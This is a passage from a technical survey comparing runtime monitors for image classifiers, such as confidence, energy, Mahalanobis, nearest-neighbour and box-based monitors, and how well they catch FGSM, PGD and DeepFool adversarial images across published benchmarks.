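Sun, Ming and their co-authors divide each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters, and measure the Euclidean distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image. An abnormal image should have few training images nearby. This method doesn't assume any shape for the clouds. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50.

The monitor's average FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 network was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for energy and 57.7% for MSP. However, the monitor has to store a reference set of training features and search it for every new image, according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026).

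### Outside-the-Box

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use ranges instead of distances. For each class, they take the training images that the network classifies correctly and cluster them by their features. They then record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster, and these ranges form a box. At runtime, the monitor accepts an image if its features lie inside any of the boxes for the predicted class, and rejects it otherwise.

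The monitor outputs only yes or no, so *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) could not compute an AUROC for it, which requires varying a threshold on a score. Engineers can still make the monitor more lenient by enlarging the boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues get a graded score by counting how many features fall outside their ranges. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) uses ranges that contain about 95% of the training values, so that a single outlier cannot widen a box.

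Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network with two features and two classes, here called A and B. The box for class A, built from four training images, spans 0.30 to 0.52 in the first feature and 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. The box for class B, built from five other images, spans 0 to 0.04 in the first and 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. The table gives the results of all three feature-based methods on four invented images that the network assigns to class A, using the same nine training images and k = 1.

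| Features | Box for class A | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.48) | Inside | 2.8 | 0.030 |
| (0.40, 0.57) | Outside | 7.3 | 0.024 |
| (0.80, 0.96) | Outside | 239 | 0 |
| (0.20, 0.40) | Outside | 16.4 | 0.124 |

For comparison, the largest squared Mahalanobis distance among the training images is 5.0. The images at (0.49, 0.48) and (0.40, 0.57) are equally far from the mean of class A, (0.40, 0.48), but the Mahalanobis distance is larger for (0.40, 0.57) because the training images vary less in the second feature.

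The features (0.80, 0.96) are twice those of a training image. Dividing by length removes the difference, so the nearest-neighbour method scores this image as normal, although its Mahalanobis distance is very large. The image at (0.20, 0.40) lies about halfway between the two classes, and its direction is also abnormal.

### What each monitor expects

| Monitor | What it reads | What it expects of an abnormal image |
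|---|---|---|
| MSP | Differences between logits | Low confidence |
| Energy | All logits, including their overall level | Low logits |
| ReAct | Logits recomputed from capped features | A few very large features, and low confidence or low logits after capping |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Features far from every class mean, relative to normal variation |
| Nearest neighbour | Direction of the feature vector | Few training images nearby |
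| Outside-the-Box | Features and predicted class | At least one feature outside the ranges in every box for that class |

These expectations can fail even without an attacker. Azeem and colleagues tested monitors on an MNIST classifier. The energy score had an AUROC of 82% on characters from another dataset but 21% on MNIST digits with inverted colours, so it usually ranked the inverted digits as more normal than the originals. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 98% on both of these sets but only 64% on digits with increased contrast.

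### Predictions for confidence and energy

The way each attack works suggests how it should affect the scores. These are predictions, and only measurements on real classifiers can confirm them.

DeepFool should be easy for MSP to detect, because it stops near a tie between two classes. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) makes the same argument about any attack that stops at around 50% confidence. The researchers also constrained their attack so that the softmax output looked typical of clean images. This avoided low confidence, but the attacked images had to be of lower quality, which makes the change more visible.

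Energy should detect DeepFool images less reliably than MSP, because its score depends on how the attack brings the top two logits together. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, −E is 4.17. If the attack brings the top two together at 3, −E falls to 3.76 and the image looks more abnormal. If it only raises the second logit to 4, −E rises to 4.72 and the image looks more normal. MSP falls below 50% in both cases. On a real classifier, the top logit usually starts far above the others, so the top two probably meet well below its original value. Energy should therefore still detect most DeepFool images.

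PGD should have the opposite effect, because it keeps raising the loss after the prediction is already wrong. With enough steps, the classifier can become more confident in the wrong class than it is in its predictions on clean images, and MSP's AUROC would then fall below 50%. No threshold would fix this, because one strict enough to reject the attacked images would also reject most clean ones.

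A higher loss only guarantees lower confidence in the true class. Two wrong classes could split the rest, leaving MSP at about 50%. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) shows that an attacker can do this deliberately by raising the logits of two classes far above all others, which gives the image extreme logits but low confidence. MSP would reject such an image, but energy would accept it as exceptionally normal.

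Ordinary iterative attacks seem to push an image towards a single class. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 images through an iterative version of FGSM on a ResNet-50. Average confidence rose to almost 100% within a couple of steps, and the largest logit kept rising after that. If PGD behaves the same way, extra steps will soon barely change the MSP score but will keep making the image look more normal to an energy monitor.

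ReAct caps feature activations, so it should help against PGD only if the high logit comes from a few very large features. If the logit comes from moderate increases in many features, most of those features stay below the cap.

FGSM's effect on the score is harder to predict because the attack takes one step and stops. A failed attempt often leaves the classifier correct but less confident, and a strict monitor would reject that correct prediction. A successful attempt may end just past the decision boundary or far beyond it. MSP should catch some of these errors, but maxout networks made high-confidence errors in the 2014 experiments, which suggests that it will miss others.

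### Predictions for features

A classifier has far more features than logits. The CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues has 512 features and ten logits, so its features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Such a change doesn't affect the MSP or energy scores, which are computed from the logits, but it can affect a score based on the distance between features.

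PGD's loss depends on the features only through the logits, so it neither rewards nor penalizes unusual features in directions that don't affect the logits. A PGD image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class with 100% confidence may therefore still have unusual features. Lee and colleagues similarly argued for using features because a classifier can be very confident about an abnormal image that lies far from the decision boundary.

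Whether a monitor detects the image depends on where its features end up:

- Among the training images of the wrong class, they look normal to all three feature-based methods.
- Far beyond those training images in the same direction, like (0.80, 0.96) in the table, they look abnormal by Mahalanobis distance and to the box monitor, but normal by nearest-neighbour distance.
- Off to one side, they should look abnormal to all three.

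The rising logits on the ResNet-50 suggest that iterative attacks often move inputs beyond the training images, though they may also move them sideways.

DeepFool moves the features only far enough to change the prediction. If the classes are well separated, the features end up in the gap between them, for example at (0.20, 0.40), and all three monitors may flag the image. If the classes are close together, the features may still look like those of the original class. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores don't take the predicted class into account, so an image with the features of a cat can pass as a normal cat even though the network now classifies it as a truck. The box monitor compares the image only with the boxes for trucks, so it is more likely to reject it. For example, the features (0.49, 0.48) are inside the box for class A. If the network predicted class B instead, the box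 monitor would reject the image, while the other two scores would stay the same.

The choice of layer probably matters too. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at several depths of a CIFAR-10 network, and the earlier layers often separated DeepFool images from clean ones better than the final features did. ReAct detected unfamiliar scenes and textures best when applied to the penultimate layer. A monitor that works well on new classes may therefore use the wrong layer for detecting DeepFool images.

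FGSM usually changes an image much more in L2 norm than DeepFool does, which should make the image's features more unusual, especially at large budgets. But the features would be more unusual whether or not the attack succeeded, so a feature-based monitor may also reject many images that the classifier still labels correctly.

| Score | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Catches some errors, and rejects some failed attempts | Misses most errors; AUROC may be below 50% | Catches most errors |
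| Energy | Similar to MSP | Misses most errors if the top logit keeps rising | Catches many errors, less reliably than MSP |
| ReAct | Little change | Helps only if a few features are very large | Little change |
| Mahalanobis | Reacts more at large budgets, even to failed attempts | May catch errors that MSP misses | Depends on the layer and on how far apart the classes are |
| Nearest neighbour | Same as Mahalanobis | May catch errors if the direction of the features is unusual | Same as Mahalanobis |
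| Outside-the-Box | Same as Mahalanobis | May catch errors that MSP misses | More likely to catch errors than the two distances |

### The two-variable example with a monitor

We can now add a monitor to the earlier example. The margin was f(u, v) = 0.12 − u + 0.2v − 5uv, and the classifier was right while f was positive. Suppose the classifier has two classes and the difference between their logits is 20f. The factor of 20 makes the confidences more realistic and does not change where the attacks end up.

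The confidence in the predicted class is 1/(1 + exp(−20|f|)). The monitor uses MSP and rejects any prediction with a confidence below 0.9.

| Input | f | Prediction | Confidence | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.12 | Right | 0.917 | Accepts |
| FGSM | 0.08 | Right | 0.832 | Rejects |
| DeepFool | −0.0025 | Wrong | 0.513 | Rejects |
| PGD | −0.24 | Wrong | 0.992 | Accepts |

The classifier's confidence on the DeepFool image was 0.502 before the 2% overshoot, so the overshoot has little effect on the monitor's score. The classifier's confidence is higher for its wrong prediction on the PGD image than for its correct prediction on the clean image.

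Whether the monitor's decisions count as correct depends on the definition used, so the table shows the results under OMS and under both views of attacked images in OOD detection.

| Input | Monitor | OOD, attacked images count as OOD | OOD, slightly altered images count as in-distribution | OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accepts | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| FGSM | Rejects | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
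| DeepFool | Rejects | Correct | False alarm | Correct |
| PGD | Accepts | Miss | Correct | Miss |

If attacked images count as OOD, the monitor has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 100%. Under OMS, both are 50%, because the monitor caught one of the two errors and one of its two rejections was unnecessary. If slightly altered images count as in-distribution, there was nothing to catch, and both rejections were false alarms.

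Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let the FGSM image through. OMS precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, so the monitor would be more useful. Its score on OOD detection would get worse, however, because attacked images count as OOD there and recall would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Rejecting the PGD image would require a threshold above 0.992, and the monitor would then reject all four inputs.

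The monitor might have caught PGD if the attack had stopped earlier. The confidence in the predicted class after each step was as follows.

| PGD step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.599 | 0.760 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| Prediction | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

After three steps of PGD, the prediction is already wrong, and the monitor rejects the input. After four steps, the monitor accepts it. The number of steps used in a test can therefore determine whether the monitor appears to catch the attack.

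An energy monitor could give either result on the same four inputs, because the margin determines only the difference between the two logits. The table shows −E for two choices of logits whose difference is 20f.

| Input | Logits 10f and −10f | Logits 20f and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.29 | 2.49 |
| FGSM | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| PGD | 2.41 | 0.01 |

With logits of 10f and −10f, PGD raises the wrong class's logit, and its image gets the most normal score of the four. With logits of 20f and 0, PGD can only lower the true class's logit, and its image gets the most abnormal score. In this second case, a threshold of 1 on −E would accept both correct predictions and reject both errors. The predictions, confidences and attacks are identical in the two cases. The ResNet-50 results are closer to the first case, because the largest logit kept rising.

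## How often monitors catch the three attacks

In published tests, no monitor catches FGSM, PGD and DeepFool images equally well. Monitors that use the logits catch many FGSM and DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 but miss nearly all PGD images, which they tend to score as more normal than unaltered images. Mahalanobis distance catches PGD images well on some classifiers but can be no better than chance on FGSM and DeepFool. Some studies measure how well a monitor separates attacked images from originals, whether or not the attack succeeded, while others measure how many wrong predictions it catches.

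### Three monitors in 2021

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors, ODIN, Outside-the-Box and ALOOC, on 79 datasets. ALOOC learns to reconstruct images of each class and flags an image that it reconstructs badly. The classifier was LeNet, with about 100,000 weights. Each dataset mixed ordinary images with one kind of abnormal image: new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as fog or rotation, or FGSM attacks.

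The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, though there were exceptions, such as ALOOC's MCC of 0.81 on German traffic signs with heavy snow. ODIN ranked first on more datasets than any other monitor, but the differences were not statistically significant.

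The monitors also made the system worse on ordinary images, because they rejected many correct predictions. On German traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, and adding a monitor reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.64.

The table gives the FGSM results, scored as OOD detection.

| Dataset | Monitor | Attacked images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ALOOC | 71% | 89% | −0.23 |
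| CIFAR-10 | Outside-the-Box | 84% | 92% | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 19% | 14% | 0.06 |
| German traffic signs | ALOOC | 41% | 22% | 0.19 |
| German traffic signs | Outside-the-Box | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |
| German traffic signs | ODIN | 98% | 92% | 0.11 |

On traffic signs, Outside-the-Box caught every attacked image because it flagged every image, attacked or not. On CIFAR-10, both Outside-the-Box and ALOOC flagged ordinary images more often than attacked ones. The best result was ALOOC's on traffic signs, where it flagged 41% of attacked images, about twice its rate for ordinary images.

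These results partly reflect the thresholds. For ODIN, the researchers set the threshold at the lowest confidence it gave to any training image. That should accept nearly all ordinary images, yet ODIN rejected 92% of the ordinary traffic signs, so the threshold clearly did not transfer to the test images. A better threshold might have made the same scores useful.

Some of the FGSM attacks that the monitor missed may have failed to fool the classifier, which means the monitor accepted correct predictions in those cases. Ferreira and colleagues interpreted the missed attacks as wrong predictions.

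### Six monitors scored in two ways

Guérin and colleagues scored six monitors on both OOD detection and error detection (OMS). The monitors were MSP, energy, ReAct combined with each of those two, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box. They used the same 54 scenarios as in the perfect-detector experiment. For each pair of monitors, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one did consistently better than the other across the scenarios.

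The comparison between monitors depended on whether the researchers counted errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD images. The benefit of adding ReAct to MSP or energy was also clearer for errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

One likely reason is that Outside-the-Box checks each image against the boxes for the predicted class. It can therefore reject ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels, and these rejections count as false alarms only under OOD scoring.

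The researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score for every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold. An engineer could not find that threshold without labelled examples of the abnormal images, so the comparison shows best-case scores for those monitors.

Leaving out misclassified training images raised Outside-the-Box's recall from 0.75 to 0.77, a consistent gain across scenarios (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Precision was slightly but consistently worse (p = 0.0016). Recall varied between scenarios by much more than this gain, with a standard deviation of 0.19 before the change and 0.18 after.

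Only 18 of the 54 scenarios involved attacks, and the comparison pooled them with scenarios involving new classes and covariate shifts. It shows that the scoring rule can change which monitor looks best, but it does not show which monitor is best against PGD or DeepFool.

### Sixteen detectors on the same attacks

Lorenz and colleagues reported results for each attack separately. They tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. The classifiers included a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, another for CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet. FGSM and PGD had an L∞ budget of 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and DeepFool used the L2 norm. All three attacks came from the Foolbox library.

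| Classifier | Accuracy on original images | FGSM success | PGD success | DeepFool success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.32% | 59.21% | 99.88% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.19% | 91.99% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 76.19% | 93.33% | 99.97% | 100% |

The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating attacked images from originals. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant that subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images. The last column gives the median AUROC of all 16 detectors, calculated from the published results.

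| Attack | Dataset | MSP | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Median of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 81.14 | 81.04 | 79.84 | 79.22 | 80.66 | 82.08 | 80.25 |
| FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 85.08 | 88.14 | 88.27 | 51.31 | 79.46 | 84.69 | 85.36 |
| FGSM | ImageNet-1K | 70.45 | 74.42 | 74.14 | 52.93 | 73.33 | 68.43 | 71.44 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 43.62 | 39.61 | 45.19 | 84.48 | 82.70 | 69.18 | 40.70 |
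| PGD | CIFAR-100 | 27.04 | 24.49 | 25.13 | 84.18 | 77.08 | 43.07 | 24.81 |
| PGD | ImageNet-1K | 4.08 | 0.12 | 4.15 | 99.95 | 95.23 | 55.74 | 0.56 |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 86.85 | 84.71 | 84.16 | 79.60 | 85.75 | 85.84 | 84.08 |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-100 | 65.92 | 65.44 | 65.49 | 52.53 | 80.96 | 63.06 | 65.44 |
| DeepFool | ImageNet-1K | 60.76 | 63.79 | 62.88 | 49.18 | 65.11 | 58.09 | 61.85 |

Against PGD, 11 of the 16 detectors scored below 50% on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 13 on ImageNet. The energy score got 0.12% on ImageNet, which means it rated a randomly chosen PGD image as more normal than a randomly chosen original in more than 99.8% of pairs.

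Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, but credited the two Mahalanobis methods with partial success on ImageNet against FGSM and PGD. Their results support this for PGD, but the ordinary Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance on FGSM. The relative version was the most consistent. It was the only detector above 60% in all nine rows, but it never exceeded 81% on CIFAR-100 or 74% on ImageNet except against PGD.

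The study also reports FPR95, which it describes as the share of attacked images that pass as normal. AUROC doesn't show this share directly. By that description, MSP accepted 99.34% of PGD images, 67.16% of FGSM images and 39.78% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance accepted 47.81%, 64.24% and 54.04%. The lowest rates among all 16 detectors were 47.81% for PGD, 54.89% for FGSM and 38.78% for DeepFool, each from a different detector, so choosing the best one would require knowing the attack.

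Mahalanobis distance flagged about 52% of PGD images, far more than the 7.13% that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. Their perturbation budget was only 1/255, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Whether failed attacks count

Lorenz and colleagues do not state whether they removed failed attacks before scoring the detectors. That choice could greatly affect the scores for FGSM on CIFAR-10, where about 41% of the attempts failed, but it hardly affects those for PGD and DeepFool, which succeeded on at least 99.88% of images.

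If the researchers kept the failures, the reported AUROC is a weighted average of one value for successful attacks and one for failed attacks. MSP's 81.14% would then be

0.5921 × (AUROC on successes) + 0.4079 × (AUROC on failures).

The second AUROC can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the first can be anything from 68% to 100%. That range is too wide to tell how well MSP catches FGSM errors on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where FGSM succeeded 93.33% of the time, the same calculation gives a narrower range of 68% to 75%.

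Neither figure is an OMS score, because AUROC treats all the original images as normal, including those the classifier gets wrong without any attack. On ImageNet, the classifier got almost a quarter of the originals wrong. A detector that gave those images high suspicion scores would have a lower AUROC, even though it had caught real errors.

### PGD and the predicted effects

PGD affected the logit-based monitors much as predicted. MSP scored below 50% on all three datasets, so the wrong predictions tended to be more confident than ordinary ones. Energy did worse than MSP on all three, which fits the prediction that extra PGD steps keep raising the largest logit after confidence has nearly reached 100%. ReAct gained at most six percentage points over energy, which suggests that only a small part of the high logits came from a few very large features.

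The classifiers' confidence on the original images may help explain why the results were so much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet classifier got only 76% of the originals right, and a classifier with that accuracy is usually only moderately confident about many images. An attacked image with a confidence near 100% will then look more normal than most of them. On CIFAR-10, many originals already have a confidence near 100%, so PGD has less room to exceed it.

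Mahalanobis distance separated PGD images from originals almost perfectly on ImageNet, so PGD must have produced unusual features, even though the logits looked exceptionally normal. The nearest-neighbour monitor was close to chance on the same images, at 55.74%. That monitor ignores the length of the feature vector, so PGD most likely moved the features far beyond those of the training images in a familiar direction. The invented image at (0.80, 0.96) showed the same pattern.

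FGSM used the same budget as PGD and changed nearly every pixel value by the full amount, so its total change was at least about as large. Yet Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 52.93% on FGSM images from ImageNet, so the size of the pixel change cannot explain the result on PGD. That result probably arises because PGD keeps following the gradient and moves the features much further.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested masked PGD, which changes only a small, visible square of the image but has no limit on how much each pixel value changes. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 89.98% for Mahalanobis distance and 22.21% for MSP, a smaller gap than when the attack could change the whole image.

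### DeepFool was harder to catch than predicted

MSP had the highest AUROC of the 16 detectors against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, at 86.85%. This only partly matches the prediction. If DeepFool stops near a tie between two classes, one would expect MSP to do best, but with a higher AUROC than this.

An AUROC of 86.85% means that in about 13% of pairs of an original and an attacked image, the classifier was no more confident on the original. If its confidence on every DeepFool image were near 50%, its confidence on at least 13% of the originals would be near 50% or lower. Unless it was underconfident, it would then misclassify at least half of those originals, or 6.6% of the test set. It misclassified only 4.68%, so its confidence on many DeepFool images must have been well above 50%.

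DeepFool often overshoots the decision boundary, as in the *SuperDeepFool* experiments, which could explain these confidences.

MSP's AUROC was only 65.92% on CIFAR-100 and 60.76% on ImageNet. The classifiers for these datasets make many more mistakes on the original images, so low confidence on those images is less unusual.

File storage could also have weakened the ImageNet result. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median DeepFool change of 0.31 on ImageNet, which is about 0.2 brightness levels per value over the 150,528 values of a standard 224 × 224 image. If the testers saved the attacked images as 8-bit files before scoring them, rounding would have removed most of the change, and some images might no longer have fooled the classifier. The 100% success rate doesn't rule this out, because the testers may have measured it before saving.

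Energy was slightly worse than MSP at catching DeepFool images from CIFAR-10, as predicted, but slightly better at catching those from ImageNet. The differences are too small and inconsistent to support the predicted ranking.

The Mahalanobis distance monitor's score dropped from 79.60% on CIFAR-10 to about 50% on the other two datasets. This fits the prediction that its performance would depend on how far apart the classes are, since the other two datasets have 100 and 1,000 classes, some of which look much alike.

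### A larger budget on traffic signs

The feature-based monitors did better in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Gasimov tested six types of classifier on four traffic-sign datasets, three of photographs and one of computer-generated images, using FGSM, ten-step PGD, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The L∞ budget was 0.1 (about 25/255), three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

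The thesis proposes a monitor based on a normalizing flow, a model that learns from ordinary examples alone how probable an image is. The monitor gives each new image a likelihood and flags it if the likelihood is low. One version uses only the pixels, so its score does not depend on the classifier. The table, calculated from the thesis's results, gives the median AUROC over the 24 combinations of dataset and classifier, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

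| Monitor | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.0% (65.4–99.3%) | 60.8% (19.0–92.9%) |
| Energy | 77.3% (0.6–97.1%) | 63.7% (16.4–93.9%) |
| Mahalanobis | 95.2% (86.9–99.5%) | 93.9% (74.6–99.1%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 95.0% (82.1–99.2%) | 93.2% (74.8–98.2%) |
| Normalizing flow, pixels only | 99.7% (73.5–100%) | 99.1% (83.5–100%) |

MSP again did worse on PGD than on FGSM, though it fell below 50% in only nine of the 24 combinations. Weak attacks could partly explain why it didn't fall below 50% more often. On LISA, a dataset of American traffic signs, the ResNet-18 still classified 29.55% of the PGD images correctly, but only 0.65% of the Auto-PGD images. If the tests included failed attacks, many of the PGD images that MSP scored were not confident errors.

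The feature-based monitors caught FGSM much better here than in the ImageNet tests. The larger perturbation budget is a plausible reason, since FGSM at 25/255 changes most pixel values a lot, but the datasets and classifiers also differ. The larger budget also makes detection easier for a monitor that uses only pixel values. Such a monitor may do much worse on DeepFool's smaller changes, which the thesis did not test.

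Energy's lowest FGSM result, 0.6%, comes from a classifier that first corrects the position and angle of the sign. With the same classifier and dataset, MSP had an AUROC of 99.3%. The attacked images must have had low confidence but unusually high logits, probably because the attack raised several logits at once. MSP and energy can therefore score the same images in opposite ways, although both use the same logits.

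A monitor with a high AUROC in these tests can also raise many false alarms under OMS, because some classifiers still classified many of the attacked images correctly. Under FGSM, the ResNet-18 on LISA classified 70.81% of the attacked images correctly.

Gasimov also built a version of the flow that uses the classifier's internal features as well as the pixels. It detected attacks less well when the features came from deeper layers. Gasimov's explanation is that a successful attack makes the deep features resemble those of the wrong class, so they look normal. This can only be part of the explanation, because Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also use the classifier's features and had a median AUROC above 93% on the same PGD attacks.

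The thesis concludes that the pixel-only flow is the better design. It is faster, adding about 0.3 milliseconds per image in the tests on LISA, compared with 10.4 milliseconds for the combined version on the ResNet-18. The evidence on detection is more mixed, because the combined version with features from the first layer had the higher AUROC against PGD in 12 of the 24 combinations.

### Successful attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate

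A monitor that rejects 5% of ordinary images would reject 90 a minute from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) therefore tests its monitor at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It also counts only attacked images that fooled the classifier, so its figures are the most direct measure of how many errors a monitor catches.

TERMon is a small hardware monitor that checks eight numbers for each prediction:

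- the mean and standard deviation of the image's values
- the mean activity of the first layer and the share of its outputs that are zero
- the largest activation in a later layer
- the highest softmax confidence, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the confidence is spread over the classes

For each class, the monitor stores a normal range for each of the eight numbers. It flags a prediction if any number falls outside its range for the predicted class, much as Outside-the-Box does with features.

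Sateesan and Dushku attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.0% accuracy, using 4,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. FGSM produced 3,233 images that fooled the classifier, and ten-step PGD produced 3,339. At 84% accuracy, the classifier should get about 3,360 of the original images right, so if the counts exclude images it already got wrong, PGD fooled it on almost every image it had classified correctly.

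| Monitor | Ordinary images flagged | Successful PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TERMon, separate ranges for each class | 1.03% | 16.1% |
| Same eight numbers, one range for all classes | 0.96% | 4.1% |
| Same eight numbers, Mahalanobis distance | 1% | 2.5% |

TERMon flagged only 1.3% of successful FGSM images (about 40 of 3,233), hardly more than its false-alarm rate. It flagged about 540 of the 3,339 successful PGD images.

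The monitor was almost four times as likely to flag a PGD image when it used separate ranges for each class. Sateesan and Dushku attribute this to the monitor comparing the image with the ranges for the wrong class. Outside-the-Box should have the same advantage over the two distance scores.

The low Mahalanobis figure comes from a monitor that used only the eight summary numbers, at a strict threshold. The monitors that did much better on ImageNet and traffic signs used the classifier's features, so the results are compatible.

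The strict threshold also helps explain why TERMon missed FGSM. Its designers split the allowed false-alarm rate of 1% across eight numbers and both ends of each range, which leaves 0.0625% for each end. The monitor therefore rejects an image for low confidence only if the classifier's confidence is as low as on the least confident 1 in 1,600 or so ordinary images of the predicted class. A classifier that gets 16% of ordinary images wrong probably makes uncertain predictions much more often than 1 time in 1,600, so an FGSM error with moderate confidence passes. The researchers did not test DeepFool, but most of its images would probably pass for the same reason.

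TERMon was much better at detecting damage to the classifier than at detecting adversarial inputs. When random changes to the stored weights severely reduced accuracy, it flagged 88.1% of predictions on average. Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that it protects against adversarial inputs.

AUROC can hide poor performance at a strict threshold. The entropy of the softmax output separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 83.6%, but it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-alarm rate. MSP had similar AUROCs in the CIFAR-10 tests, 81.14% on FGSM images and 86.85% on DeepFool images, so it could also have a very low detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

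## What changes when the attack is known in advance

Some papers report that a detector catches nearly every adversarial input, while Lorenz and colleagues found that none of their 16 detectors was adequate. Much of the disagreement arises because many researchers tuned their detectors on examples of the same attack that they later used to test them.

Researchers can use examples of a known attack to tune a monitor's score or set its threshold. For instance, they might use them to choose how much weight the score gives each layer of the network. In both cases, the test result is better than an engineer should expect against an unanticipated attack.

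### How Lee and colleagues combined layers

The full detector of Lee and colleagues measures the Mahalanobis distance at every layer, after the slight change to the image. The score of layer ℓ, M(ℓ), is the negative of this distance, so a higher score means a more normal image. The detector then adds up the scores with a weight α(ℓ) for each layer,

α(1)M(1) + α(2)M(2) + … + α(L)M(L),

and compares the total with a threshold.

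The weights come from logistic regression on a validation set of normal and abnormal images, fitted to predict 1 for normal images and 0 for abnormal ones (*Igeood*, 2022). *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) points out that this step needs samples from the abnormal test set. When the method is used to detect attacks, the abnormal images are attacked ones. The class means and covariances still come only from training data, but the final score comes from a small classifier trained to separate attacked images from originals.

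In an invented example of what can go wrong, a detector uses an early layer and the last layer, with the distances at both rescaled so that ordinary images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attack A raises the last-layer distance by 4 and does not affect the early layer. Attack B raises the early-layer distance by 2 but lowers the last-layer distance by 1, because the image resembles a typical member of the wrong class at that layer. If the two distances vary independently and each keeps a standard deviation of 1, the AUROCs are as follows.

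| Weights (early layer, last layer) | AUROC on attack A | AUROC on attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for attack A (0, 1) | 99.8% | 24% |
| Best for attack B (2, −1) | 10% | 94% |
| Equal (1, 1) | 98% | 69% |

Researchers who fitted and tested the detector on the same attack would report 99.8% for one attack and 94% for the other. If they tested it on one attack with weights fitted to the other, the detector would rank attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones.

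### A test with known and unknown attacks

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on Lee's detector in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They tested two CIFAR-100 classifiers, VGG16 (a convolutional network with 77.00% accuracy) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer with 86.64% accuracy). They attacked both with PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner (C&W) and the basic iterative method (BIM), the forerunner of PGD, and scored only attacks that changed a correct prediction into a wrong one.

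For each attack, the table gives the AUROC with layer weights fitted on examples of that attack and with layer weights fitted on examples of the other three. It also gives the AUROC of a simpler version that uses only the layer before the logits and needs no layer weights.

| Attack | VGG16: one layer | VGG16: fitted on other attacks | VGG16: fitted on same attack | ViT: one layer | ViT: fitted on other attacks | ViT: fitted on same attack |
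|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56% | 90% | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 57% | 87% | 94% | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| BIM | 42% | 70% | 78% | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| C&W | 47% | 54% | 65% | 74% | 57% | 60% |

The one-layer result for DeepFool on VGG16 is 57%, close to the 52.53% that Lorenz and colleagues measured for Mahalanobis distance on a different CIFAR-100 network. Using several layers, with weights fitted on DeepFool images, raises the AUROC to 94%. Two papers could therefore both test "the Mahalanobis detector" against DeepFool and reach opposite conclusions.

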